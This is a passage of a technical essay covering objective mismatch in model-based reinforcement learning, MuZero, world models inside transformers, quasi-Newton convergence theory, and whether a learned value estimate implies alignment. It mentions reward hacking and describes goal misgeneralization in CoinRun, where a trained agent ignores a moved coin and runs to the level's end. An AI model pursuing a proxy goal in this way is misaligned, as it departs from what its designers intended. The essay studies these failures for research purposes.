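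Suppose a robot's records contain 99 steps on open floor for every step at a ledge. One model is off by 10 cm on the floor and exact at the ledge, so its mean squared error is 0.0099 square metres. Another is exact on the floor but misses the ledge, where its prediction is off by 50 cm, so its mean squared error is 0.0025 square metres. The second model's error is about a quarter of the first's, but a robot that plans with the second model walks off the ledge.

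### Likelihood and reward

Lambert, Amos and colleagues named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and measured it on two simulated tasks. They collected 1,000 models of cartpole, where a cart must balance a pole, and 2,400 models of the half-cheetah, a running robot. They compared each model's log-likelihood with the reward a planner earned using it.

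Models that assigned a higher likelihood to recordings of expert behaviour tended to lead to higher reward when used for planning. This relationship weakened as the test data covered more of the state space, and there was no clear trend on data from the whole space. A model can therefore predict most of the state space badly and still support good control, because a cart that keeps its pole upright never visits most of it.

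The same experiments also showed that a planner can do poorly with an accurate model. Lambert and colleagues started with a cartpole model with which the planner earned a reward of 176. They adjusted the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make the planner do worse without lowering the likelihood the model assigned to the data. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood on data from the agent's own runs improved slightly. The two models led to similar plans except for one peak in the actions at step 25.

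This experiment deliberately sabotaged a single model and tested it in five trials, so we can't infer from it how often such failures arise without sabotage. But it shows that they can occur even when a model has a good likelihood. Lambert and colleagues found a milder version in ordinary training. When they tested cartpole models throughout training, the reward peaked at a very different time from the accuracy on held-out data.

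They also tried giving each training example a weight that shrinks with its distance from an expert's path. This helped when data was scarce, but it requires knowing the best path in advance. Models trained only on points very close to that path did worse, because the real cart strays from it and the model then can't make useful predictions. So the model needs to be accurate in a region around good behaviour that is wide enough to include the agent's own mistakes.

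Greater accuracy does sometimes bring greater reward. *ε-WM* (2026) compares several models, using the same planning method, on a control task in which joints fail. The most accurate model also earned the highest return, 93.1, 13.8 more than a rival called MOLe.

Other comparisons found less benefit. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024) examines methods that use a dynamics model to look a few steps further ahead when estimating values. Replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics, which removes all model error, brought only limited gains in final performance. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agents TD-MPC2 and MR.Q had similar errors in their dynamics and value predictions, but the same planning procedure improved TD-MPC2 on nearly all tasks and consistently made MR.Q worse. One possible reason is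 that planning leads an agent to states where its estimates are less reliable, and the average error over familiar states would barely reflect this.

The problem recurs in world models that generate video. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that scoring these models on picture quality repeats the mismatch that Lambert and colleagues described. *World-in-World* (2025) tested such models by letting agents plan with them. Visual quality alone did not guarantee success, and whether the generated video followed the actions the agent was considering mattered more.

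### Value equivalence

If a planner uses a model only to compare values, the model can leave out anything that doesn't affect them. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that gives each state a value, one update of the values is

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\, v(s')\big],$$

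where $\pi$ chooses the action and the environment, or a model of it, supplies the reward and the next state $s'$. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if it gives the same update as the environment for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$.

For example, a robot moves along a corridor towards a charger, past a lamp that alternates between red and green. The robot's model leaves out the lamp, so it can't predict the colour better than chance. The robot moves from square 3 to square 4 and gets no reward for the move, with $\gamma = 0.9$. If square 4 has a value of 10 whatever the colour, the environment and the model both give an update of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, so leaving out the lamp doesn't make the update wrong.

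Suppose a new task makes square 4 worth 10 when the lamp is green and 0 when it is red, and the lamp is about to turn green. The correct update is still 9, but the model gives $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$. Only the function that the model has to support has changed; the model and the corridor are the same as before.

Enlarging the set of policies or the set of functions leaves fewer models that qualify. With all policies and all functions, only the true model remains. The same pattern appears in theorems linking competence over many goals to an accurate model. Grimm and colleagues calculated how quickly the set of qualifying models shrinks. With 100 states and 4 actions, the transition probabilities contain 39,600 free numbers. Requiring correct updates for every policy leaves up to 36,000 of them free with 10 independent value functions and none with 100.

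An agent can plan well for a single reward with an inaccurate model of the environment. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) proves that a model is good enough for optimal planning if it gives the correct long-run value of every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state).

The theory also explains why training a small model to predict accurately can waste its capacity. Grimm and colleagues proved that the model with the highest likelihood may not be value equivalent even when another model of the same size is. They trained models in a grid of four rooms, a ball-catching game and cartpole, either to maximise likelihood or to give correct updates for a chosen set of value functions. The second method generally led to better policies, especially when the models were small.

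*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tests this more directly by keeping the total error nearly constant and changing which predictions it affects. In its small grid world, an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the twelve numbers describing the state matter for this task, and the other six describe distractions such as a coloured marker and a wandering object. The researchers made inaccurate models by adding noise to the predictions of the true dynamics. With noise on the distractions alone, the agent succeeded 97% of the time. With almost all the harmful noise on the relevant numbers, it succeeded 37% of the time, although the total error was within 1% of the first model's.

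The experiment's design guaranteed part of this result. The planner looked up the value of each predicted state in an exact table that used only the relevant numbers, so noise on the distractions could not have changed its choices. The effect of errors in the relevant numbers is more informative. Small errors did no harm because the planner rounded positions to the nearest square, but success collapsed once errors were large enough that positions rounded to the wrong square. Farahmand's action gap protects a greedy agent in much the same way.

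Wang and colleagues then changed the task so that the coloured marker showed which of two goals was safe. This reversed the ranking of the models, although their total errors stayed the same. Engineers who don't know in advance what matters would have to estimate it, and the researchers report that their own attempt to estimate it with a learned model didn't work.

### Training a model to predict values

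Researchers have proposed several ways to train a model for its intended use. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) lists methods that give more weight to errors where the policy gradient is large, or where a small change in the predicted state would change its value a lot. Others compare values instead of states.

Training a model by comparing values can favor an inaccurate model when outcomes are random. Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. A common training loss is the squared difference between the value of one next state drawn from the model and the value of the real next state. A perfect model's draw is independent of the real outcome, so the two values differ by 10 half of the time and the average loss is 50. A model that always predicts a state worth 6 has an average loss of $(36 + 16)/2 = 26$. Minimizing this loss would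 select the second model, even though the correct average value is 5.

*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that this whole family of losses has the problem when the model is random. The loss includes the variance of the model's predicted values, so it penalises a model for being as random as the environment. The paper's correction draws several predictions from the model, uses them to estimate that variance, and subtracts it from the loss. The paper also proves that a deterministic model can be enough to predict values one step ahead in a random environment. In the example, a model that always predicts a state worth 5 would give the right update, although no such state ever follows.

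### MuZero

The best-known system that learns a model in this way is MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. One network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and a possible action and outputs the next hidden state and a reward. A third takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value. A tree search uses all three networks to look ahead before every decision, so MuZero uses both a model and a value network at decision time.

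During training, the system runs its model forward for five steps along a recorded game. It compares the predicted rewards with the real ones, the predicted values with how the game went, and the predicted policies with the move probabilities from the search. The loss doesn't compare the hidden states with actual positions, and the hidden states don't need to contain enough information to reconstruct the board.

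MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that had the rules of chess, shogi and Go built in, and set a new record on a standard set of 57 Atari games. In Go, its learned model did as well as a perfect one even when the search ran for ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training. Extra search helped much less in the Atari games, where Schrittwieser and colleagues suspected the model was less accurate. The policy network played well in those games with almost no search.

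He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether MuZero's learned model is value equivalent. They trained a total of 80 agents across cartpole, a simulated lunar lander and the Atari game Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the rewards the model predicted with those the environment gave.

Predictions for the agent's own behaviour were very accurate one or two steps ahead, but errors grew steadily with the number of steps. Errors were also larger for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. In cartpole and the lander, models from early in training made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits planning, because a search can't find a better policy if the model gives it a poor value.

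Why, then, does planning help MuZero at all? The answer seems to lie in how the search picks actions to explore. At each point it takes the action with the highest

$$Q(z,a) + c\,\pi(a|z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)},$$

where $z$ is the hidden state, $N$ counts how often the search has tried each action, and $c$ is nearly constant. The second term is a bonus for actions that the policy network considers likely. The search therefore spends most of its time on familiar actions, and those are the ones that the model predicts best.

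He et al. removed the policy's guidance by giving every action the same probability in the formula. They also replaced the value network with random play inside the model, to isolate the model's contribution. Search with the learned model then failed completely in the lander and Breakout, and in cartpole it did far worse than search with the true dynamics. When they restored the policy's guidance, planning beat the policy network alone in cartpole and the lander, though by much less than it would have with a perfect model. It didn't beat the policy network in Breakout.

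The actual MuZero also uses its value network, and with it planning clearly improved on the policy in all three games, so its search is useful. The experiment shows that the model is reliable mainly near the behaviour that produced its data, and that the policy keeps the search near that behaviour. Avoiding everything outside their recordings similarly protected the pessimistic agents that learned to hop from wrong rewards.

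In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) found that MuZero's value estimates can stay accurate even as its predicted states get worse, which is a second protection against model errors. They trained an extra network to turn the hidden states back into pictures, and the pictures became blurrier as the model predicted further ahead. In Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, the search continued after one side had won, but the values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game.

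The search scores an action by averaging the values of all the positions explored after that action. In Go, individual values were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so their average was much more accurate than a typical single value. Averaging didn't help in Pong, where the errors mostly had the same sign, but the errors stayed within a limited range. Larger searches made the agents stronger in Go and Gomoku. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, which Guei and colleagues attribute to errors building up in the model.

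### Street directions from an incoherent map

MuZero has a separate network for the dynamics, so that network's errors are fairly easy to measure. A language model has no such network, but what it has learned about the world may still work like a dynamics model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* using Manhattan, whose true map they knew. They generated routes between places where taxi rides had begun and ended, and wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southeast". They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next turn.

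One transformer was trained on shortest routes through the streets and another on random walks. Both almost always produced legal turns. For new pairs of start and destination, 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether each model had a coherent map by checking that two routes ending at the same intersection, with the same destination, allowed the same continuations. The shortest-route model passed in only about 10% of cases, and the random-walk model in about half. The researchers also reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, and it had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. When they added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional mistakes don't explain the impossible streets.

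They then forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's turn with a random legal one. A route counted as a success if the model still reached the destination using only legal turns.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

When detours instead forced the legal turn that the model rated least likely, a 1% chance of a detour at each turn lowered the shortest-route model's success from 99% to 66%. The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 turns, so detours at that rate would disrupt roughly a third of them. The model seems to have failed almost every time a detour forced it off its planned route. The random-walk model's training data included far more ways of reaching each intersection, which probably explains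 why it handled detours much better.

But behaviour alone can't show what is wrong inside a model. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's internal activity and reached a different conclusion about it. They could read the taxi's current intersection from that activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also edited the activity so that it represented the taxi at a different intersection, one move from its destination. For 94% of the intersections they tested, the model then usually chose the right move from the new position, so it was using this information and not just storing it.

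Beckmann and colleagues argue that the model has a good map but sometimes loses track of its position. It represents thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns. When it is still far from its destination on a long route, which was very rare in training, the signal for its current position weakens and the pattern for another intersection can take over. Many of these errors are harmless because intersections with similar patterns tend to allow the same turns. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal after each move, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success under frequent detours rose from 63.1% to only 71.9%, so losing track of position explains only part of the model's failures.

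The same methods recovered a much poorer map from a model trained on shortest routes. Only 12.7% of intersections met the 90% standard, and the researchers could recover the correct next intersection for just 23.5% of the moves they tested. These tests could have missed a map stored in some other form, but the model's performance collapsed under detours, which suggests it had no such map. The model did have an internal signal for the direction of the destination, and changing that signal changed where the taxi went. Such a signal helps the model choose between legal turns, but it isn't enough to determine which streets connect.

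## What quasi-Newton optimization proves about inaccurate estimates

A transformer trained on shortest routes gave good directions without a coherent map, until detours forced it off its planned routes. A theorem in numerical optimization addresses similarly partial knowledge. For methods that use a learned estimate of a function's curvature to search for its minimum, the theorem identifies exactly which errors in the estimate slow the search.

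### Newton's method and its cheaper substitutes

Suppose we want the lowest point of a smooth function $f$ of $n$ variables. The gradient $g$ lists the slope in each variable, and every slope is zero at the minimum. A slope alone doesn't reveal how far away the minimum is. If the slope is 4 and changes by 1 for each unit moved, the bottom is 4 units away, but if it changes by 10 for each unit, the bottom is only 0.4 units away. This rate of change is the curvature. With several variables the curvatures form a matrix, the Hessian $H$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which slope $i$ changes as variable $j$ changes. Newton's method uses it to choose both the direction and the length of each step:

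$$x_{k+1} = x_k - H^{-1} g_k$$

If $f$ is quadratic with a minimum, one such step reaches it. But the number of operations needed to compute a step grows with the cube of the number of variables, so a thousand variables require about a billion operations.

Quasi-Newton methods replace $H$ with an estimate $B$ that they learn from the gradients they compute anyway, and their work grows only with the square of $n$. After a step $s_k = x_{k+1} - x_k$, the gradient has changed by $y_k = g_{k+1} - g_k$. The new estimate has to account for that change, a requirement known as the secant condition:

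$$B_{k+1} s_k = y_k$$

With 100 variables this gives 100 equations for the 5,050 separate numbers in a symmetric matrix, so it leaves most of $B$ undetermined. As Jin and Mokhtari (2020), in *Non-asymptotic Superlinear Convergence of Standard Quasi-Newton Methods*, explain, the usual solution is to change the old estimate as little as possible. The most popular version is BFGS, whose name comes from Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno. It keeps the inverse of $B$ as close as possible to its previous value, in a weighted sense, which leads to the update

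$$B_{k+1} = B_k - \frac{B_k s_k s_k^\top B_k}{s_k^\top B_k s_k} + \frac{y_k y_k^\top}{s_k^\top y_k}.$$

The first fraction removes the old estimate of the curvature along the step, and the second puts in the measured one.

### A fast search with a bad estimate

The function $f = \tfrac12(x_1^2 + 10x_2^2)$ has its minimum at $(0,0)$ and true curvatures of 1 and 10. In this example, the search starts at $(4,0)$ with initial curvature estimates of 2 and 500 on the diagonal of the matrix and zeros elsewhere.

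The gradient there is $(4,0)$, so the first step is $-4/2 = -2$ in the first variable and 0 in the second. The slope falls from 4 to 2 over those 2 units, so BFGS corrects the first curvature to 1. The next step is $-2/1 = -2$, which takes the first variable from 2 to 0 and reaches the minimum. The estimate of the second curvature is still 500, fifty times too high, but it had no effect because the search never moved in that direction. An initial estimate of 10 or 10,000 would have produced the same path.

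A new search starts at $(4,1)$ with the first search's final matrix, whose curvatures are 1 and 500. The gradient is $(4,10)$, so the first step takes the first coordinate straight to 0 but moves the second by only $10/500 = 0.02$.

| Step | Estimate of the second curvature | Position after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | (0, 0.98) |
| 2 | 494 | (−0.05, 0.96) |
| 3 | 12 | (−0.55, 0.13) |

The first step exposes the error but barely corrects it, because the update mostly revises the curvature along the step, and that step is almost entirely along the first variable. A much larger share of the second step is along the second variable, and the update after it removes nearly all of the error.

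### The Dennis-Moré theorem

Convergence is linear if each step shrinks the distance to the minimum by a fixed factor. If each step halves the distance, for instance, ten steps reduce it by a factor of about a thousand. Convergence is superlinear if the ratio of the new distance to the old one goes to zero. If the $k$th step divides the distance by $k$, ten steps reduce it by a factor of about 3.6 million.

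Mathematicians used to prove superlinear convergence by showing that $B$ approaches the true Hessian. Dennis and Moré (1974), in *A Characterization of Superlinear Convergence and Its Application to Quasi-Newton Methods*, found the condition that is actually necessary. Applied to minimisation, their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The function has a Hessian near the point $x_*$, and the Hessian is continuous and invertible at $x_*$. Call it $H_*$.
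- Every $B_k$ is invertible, and the method always takes the full step $-B_k^{-1} g_k$.
- The search converges to $x_*$.

Then the gradient at $x_*$ is zero and the convergence is superlinear if and only if

$$\lim_{k\to\infty} \frac{\|(B_k - H_*)\,s_k\|}{\|s_k\|} = 0.$$

The numerator is the error in $B_k$'s prediction of how the gradient changes over the step. In the first search above, the ratio is 1 at the first step and 0 at the second. The error of 490 in the second curvature doesn't affect the ratio, because the steps have no component in that direction. At the first step from $(4,1)$, the ratio is about 2.45.

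The proof is short. A full step satisfies $B_k s_k = -g_k$, so

$$(B_k - H_*)s_k = (y_k - H_* s_k) - g_{k+1}.$$

Near $x_*$ the gradient changes by almost exactly $H_*$ times the step, so the bracket becomes negligible compared with the step. The condition therefore holds exactly when the new gradient $g_{k+1}$ is negligible compared with the step. Since $H_*$ is invertible, the size of the gradient is comparable to the distance from $x_*$, so the new distance must be negligible too. The step can't be longer than the old and new distances together, so the new distance is also negligible compared with the old one, and convergence is superlinear. Conversely, under superlinear convergence each step covers nearly the whole remaining distance, so the new distance and the new gradient are negligible compared with the step, and the condition holds.

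The theorem assumes convergence and determines only its speed. A method that starts far from the solution may need to shorten its steps. Dennis and Moré showed that if the error along the steps goes to zero, such a method converges superlinearly exactly when its step lengths approach full length.

In *Structural conditions on trust-region radius updates. Part II*, Rieussec and Bastin (2026) show that a closely related condition is equivalent when the search converges to a point with positive curvature in every direction and solves for its steps accurately enough. This condition replaces $H_* s_k$ with the measured change $y_k$, so a program can compute the ratio at each step without knowing the Hessian. If the ratio goes to zero, the search is fast, but $B$ may still be wrong in directions that the search never takes. Similarly, the Bellman error can be computed from data, but a low value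 doesn't show that a critic is accurate.

### Powell's example

Dennis and Moré included an example by M. J. D. Powell in which the estimate $B$ can stay wrong permanently while the search converges. One variable, $x_1$, has its own curvature and doesn't interact with the others. The search starts with $x_1$ already at its best value, and the first row and column of $B$ are zero except for the diagonal entry. No step changes $x_1$, and no update changes that row or column. The rest of $B$ develops as if $x_1$ didn't exist, and with a suitable function of the other variables the search converges superlinearly. If the diagonal entry starts at the wrong value, it stays there, so $B$ never approaches the true matrix. The example applies to BFGS and most other quasi-Newton updates, because they build their corrections from the step, the change in gradient and products of these with $B$.

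The two searches above use a small version of it with the variables swapped. Lasting errors also occur in ordinary runs, which rarely start with one variable exactly right as this example does. *Convergence of quasi-Newton matrices generated by the symmetric rank one update* (Conn, Gould and Toint, 1991) describes using BFGS to minimise five functions of three variables until the gradient was smaller than about $10^{-28}$. Each search had then located the minimum almost perfectly, but the largest error in any entry of $B$ was still between 0.0003 and 0.002.

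### Why the errors along the steps disappear

It is less obvious why BFGS should meet the Dennis-Moré condition at all, if nothing makes $B$ accurate overall. Rodomanov and Nesterov (2020), in *Greedy Quasi-Newton Methods with Explicit Superlinear Convergence*, prove an inequality that gives a simple explanation for quadratic functions. Suppose $B$ starts at or above the true curvature in every direction. BFGS updates keep it there. Measure the total error by

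$$\sigma = \mathrm{Tr}(H^{-1}B) - n,$$

which in the example adds up how far each estimate exceeds the truth, as a multiple of the truth. With estimates of 2 and 500 against 1 and 10, $\sigma = (2-1) + (50-1) = 50$. Each update reduces $\sigma$ by at least the relative overestimate along the step just taken.

Since $\sigma$ can't fall below zero, the overestimates along all the steps of a search can't add up to more than the initial 50, so they must go to zero if the search continues indefinitely. Any error the search doesn't encounter can remain in $\sigma$ forever. In the search from $(4,0)$, the update after the first step only reduced $\sigma$ from 50 to 49.

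The Hessian of a non-quadratic function changes from point to point, which adds a little error at each update. Dennis and Moré proved that, for several common updates, the errors along the steps still go to zero if the distances to the minimum have a finite sum, which linear convergence guarantees.

### When the whole matrix must become accurate

Conn and colleagues gave conditions under which $B$ does approach the true Hessian. Their theorem concerns a different update, symmetric rank-one or SR1, which looks at how badly the old matrix predicted the change in gradient. With $r_k = y_k - B_k s_k$, it sets

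$$B_{k+1} = B_k + \frac{r_k r_k^\top}{r_k^\top s_k}.$$

Two of the theorem's five assumptions are that the function is twice continuously differentiable and that its Hessian changes at most in proportion to the distance moved. Two others are that the search converges to some point $x_*$, not necessarily a minimum, and that the denominator $r_k^\top s_k$ is never too small compared with the lengths of $r_k$ and $s_k$.

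The remaining assumption is that, from some point on, every stretch of a fixed number of steps contains $n$ steps that together cover all directions. Specifically, the matrix whose columns are these $n$ steps, scaled to length 1, must have a smallest singular value above a fixed positive number. That value would be zero if the steps missed some direction altogether. Under these assumptions, $B_k$ converges to the Hessian at $x_*$, and its error is at most a constant times the iterates' largest distance from $x_*$ over a recent stretch of steps.

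On a quadratic function, SR1 recovers the exact Hessian from any $n$ independent steps, provided its denominators aren't zero. In the example, the step from $(4,1)$ would have taken SR1's estimate of the second curvature from 500 to exactly 10, while BFGS only lowered it to 494 with the same data.

Conn and colleagues also tested SR1 and BFGS on sequences of points generated with random directions in ten variables, which should cover the space well. When the sequences ended, the largest error in SR1's matrix was below 0.0001 in every case, while for BFGS it was between 0.38 and 0.88. Schuller had earlier proved that BFGS matrices also converge when the steps cover every direction, but under several stronger assumptions, including nearly exact searches along each step. So coverage provides the information needed to correct an estimate, but the speed of correction also depends on how the update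 rule uses that information.

The coverage assumption can fail because a method is doing well. Conn and colleagues mention problems that split into independent parts. If the search finishes one part early, later steps barely change that part's variables and so barely test its curvature. SR1's own updates can also reduce coverage, because a very small denominator causes a huge correction that may push later steps into nearly the same directions.

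To fix this, Rodomanov and Nesterov choose the directions for learning separately from the search steps. Their greedy method updates $B$ along the coordinate direction with the largest relative overestimate. In the example, it would pick the second variable first and remove 49 of the 50 units of error at once. On a quadratic function, each update multiplies $\sigma$ by at most $1 - 1/(n\kappa)$, where the condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest possible curvature to the smallest. The method requires the diagonal of the true Hessian as extra information. *Explicit Convergence Rates of Greedy and Random Quasi-Newton Methods* (Lin, Ye and Zhang, 2021) extended the analysis to random directions.

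### What explicit rates add

The 1974 theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't give the number of steps a search needs to become fast. Researchers proved explicit rates only around 2020. Jin and Mokhtari proved that the error of BFGS shrinks at a rate of $(1/k)^{k/2}$ after $k$ steps, which is about $10^{-13}$ for $k = 20$. Their proof assumes that the search starts close to the minimum with a matrix close to the Hessian, so it doesn't cover a matrix as bad as the one in the example.

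Later work shows that learning the whole matrix can delay the guarantee of superlinear convergence. For a problem with $n$ variables and condition number $\kappa$, *Sharpened Quasi-Newton Methods* (Jin, Koppel and colleagues, 2022) reports that this guarantee begins after about $n \ln \kappa$ steps for ordinary BFGS and about $n\kappa \ln(n\kappa)$ for the greedy version. With 100 variables and a condition number of 1,000, that is roughly 700 steps against more than a million. The greedy method eventually converges faster because its matrix becomes accurate everywhere. These are worst-case guarantees, and actual searches may speed up much sooner, but a user who only wants the minimum often has little reason to spend extra steps making the matrix accurate.

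*Non-asymptotic Global Convergence Analysis of BFGS with the Armijo-Wolfe Line Search* (Jin, Jiang and Mokhtari, 2024) drops the requirement of a good start. If the function is strongly convex (its true curvature stays above some positive number everywhere), the paper's version of BFGS reaches the superlinear phase from any starting point and with any positive definite initial matrix, meaning one that gives positive curvature in every direction. This version adjusts each step's length until the function falls enough and the slope along the step has flattened enough.

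With a bad initial matrix, the guarantee takes effect later. For a quadratic function, the delay is proportional to the sum over directions of $\rho - 1 - \ln \rho$, where $\rho$ is the estimated curvature divided by the true curvature. In the example, the first curvature contributes 0.3 and the second 45.1. The bound therefore allows for some multiple of 45 steps, although the search from $(4,0)$ took two. Because the bound must hold for every starting point, it includes all the errors in the matrix, even those that don't affect a particular search.

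### How far the analogy with reinforcement learning goes

A compatible critic can be wrong wherever its errors don't affect the policy's update, and $B$ can be wrong in directions where the search doesn't step. Success therefore leaves much of either estimate undetermined. For example, we can't tell from a search that ends at the minimum whether the second curvature was 10 or 500. Hidden errors are likely to show up in situations that call for movement in an untested direction.

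But quasi-Newton methods receive exact gradients, a safeguard that reinforcement learning usually lacks. If $B$ is positive definite, then $-B^{-1}g$ always points downhill, however wrong $B$ is, and a short enough step lowers the function. Full steps don't guarantee convergence from every starting point, as Yu, Gao and Luo (2025) note in *Explicit Global Convergence Rates of BFGS without Line Search*. But a bad full step can supply the data that corrects the estimate. Suppose the search is at $(0,1)$ and the estimate of the second curvature is 1 instead of 10. The full step overshoots, moving the second coordinate from 1 to −9. The gradient changes from 10 to −90 over this distance of −10, which gives a curvature of exactly 10, so the next step lands on the minimum.

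Errors in the gradient weaken this protection. Suppose the true curvature is 1 and each gradient can be off by 0.01. Over a step of length 1, the measured curvature lies between 0.98 and 1.02. Over a step of 0.001, it can be anything from −19 to 21, because the errors are much larger than the real change in the gradient. *A Noise-Tolerant Quasi-Newton Algorithm for Unconstrained Optimization* (2020) warns that BFGS may behave erratically under such errors, and proposes measuring gradient differences between points that are further apart. *Analysis of the BFGS Method with Errors* (2019) proves that, with bounded errors, a modified BFGS converges only to a neighbourhood of the solution whose size depends on the errors. Policy gradients are often far noisier than this. Ilyas and colleagues studied simulated robots and found that the estimated gradient sometimes had no agreement with the true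 one.

The Hessian that a quasi-Newton method estimates also hardly changes near the minimum, so old curvature measurements stay useful. A critic's target, by contrast, changes with the policy. A reward model may get no corrections at all during policy training.

The most important difference is that errors in a reward model can move the optimum, as they do in reward hacking, because the model defines the function that the policy is trained to maximize. Errors in $B$ can make a quasi-Newton search slow or unstable, but they can't move the minimum, because the search stops where $g = 0$ and that condition doesn't include $B$.

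Suppose the intended minimum is at $(0,0)$, but a faulty objective has the gradient $(x_1 - 3,\ 10x_2)$. Its curvatures are still 1 and 10. BFGS would converge quickly to $(3,0)$, the gradient it received would shrink to zero, and the Dennis-Moré condition could hold. An exact Hessian would not reveal the mistake, because both objectives have the same Hessian.

A critic used as a baseline resembles $B$, because its errors don't change the average update. When its estimates replace later rewards, the critic is closer to the faulty objective, because its errors can change which policy training converges to.

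## The argument from a learned reward or value to alignment

A trained system may do its task well, and may contain or have learned from an accurate reward or value estimate, without being aligned. Similarly, a quasi-Newton search can use an exact Hessian and still minimise the wrong function.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) built a case in which this reasoning fails. They used PPO to train an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and nothing else earned any, so the reward was exactly what the designers intended. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach it reliably, and the critic's values were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, which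 was correct because the coin was there. But when the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

The inference to alignment needs four premises:

1. Identification: what the engineer has read really is an estimate of reward or value.
2. Governance: the estimate determines what the system does.
3. Generalisation: the estimate stays right in new situations.
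4. Uniqueness: the estimate's content fits the intended objective and no other.

Identification was easy in CoinRun because PPO's critic has its own output that anyone can read. The other three premises failed. In a language model trained without a critic, even identification is hard.

### Reading a value from activations

When a language model has no critic, researchers look for a value estimate in its activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. They usually use a probe, a simple predictor trained on activations. To build a value probe, they run the model on many problems, record the activations and whether each answer was correct, and train the probe to predict correctness from the activations. Then they test it on new problems.

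Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, use such a probe in training. In their method, POISE, the policy writes two responses to each prompt. A linear regression predicts the average reward for that prompt from the average activations near the end of the prompt and near the end of the reasoning, along with measures of how uncertain the model was about its tokens. The algorithm uses this prediction as a baseline.

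Activations from a response can reveal whether that response is correct, and a baseline that depends on the response biases the update. POISE therefore computes each response's baseline from the other response's activations. Without this precaution, a four-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks fell from 50.1% to 40.7%. PPO with a full-sized critic scored 49.3%.

On a wider set of 17 benchmarks, the same model averaged 58.1% with POISE, 56.8% with a refined version of GRPO and 56.4% with RLOO, given equal compute. In models of up to 120 billion parameters, the probe was about as accurate as a separately trained critic, or more accurate. That comparison favoured the probe somewhat, because it had information from a response and the critic did not.

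So a language model's activations contain a good deal of information about its chances of success, but the identification premise requires more. Like the critic in the earlier example, a probe could explain most of the variance in rewards by detecting only whether a problem is of an easy or a hard kind. The probe could have learned from the researchers' labels how each kind of problem relates to success, so the model itself might have no estimate of its prospects.

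The labels also determine what the probe predicts. If the verifier had accepted some wrong answers, the same procedure would have produced a probe that predicts the faulty verifier's rewards. Researchers could probably also train a probe to predict the length of a response, but that wouldn't show that the model was pursuing length.

Even a genuine estimate of success is a prediction, and a system can predict an outcome without pursuing it. Neither the POISE probe nor PPO's critic influences the deployed model.

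In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) tested whether a model needs the information that a value probe finds. They trained a probe by temporal-difference learning and then removed the inputs with the smallest weights. With less than 1% of a layer's neurons (the individual numbers in its activations) left, the probe predicted success about as well as before. They call the remaining neurons "value neurons". They also found a small set of "dopamine neurons", which track changes in the chance of success from one paragraph to the next.

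They then set 1% of the neurons in a single layer to zero, choosing the neurons in several ways, and measured the model's accuracy on MATH-500. The accuracies are averages over four layers.

| Neurons set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random neurons | 74.6% |
| Neurons from a probe for the next token | 76.4% |
| Neurons with the largest weights | 71.6% |
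| Neurons chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 65.8% |

Removing the value neurons in one of these layers lowered accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks by 16 to 40 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one of two factual recall tests and fell by 3.0 points on the other.

The model evidently needs these neurons for reasoning, but not necessarily as a value estimate. Neurons that hold intermediate results of a calculation would also help a probe predict success, and removing them would ruin the answer too. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary. They note that the value neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations, and setting those to zero could disrupt a model whatever they represent. The evidence would be more convincing if raising or lowering the supposed estimate changed the model's choices in the way expected of a value estimate.

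### The reward implied by a policy

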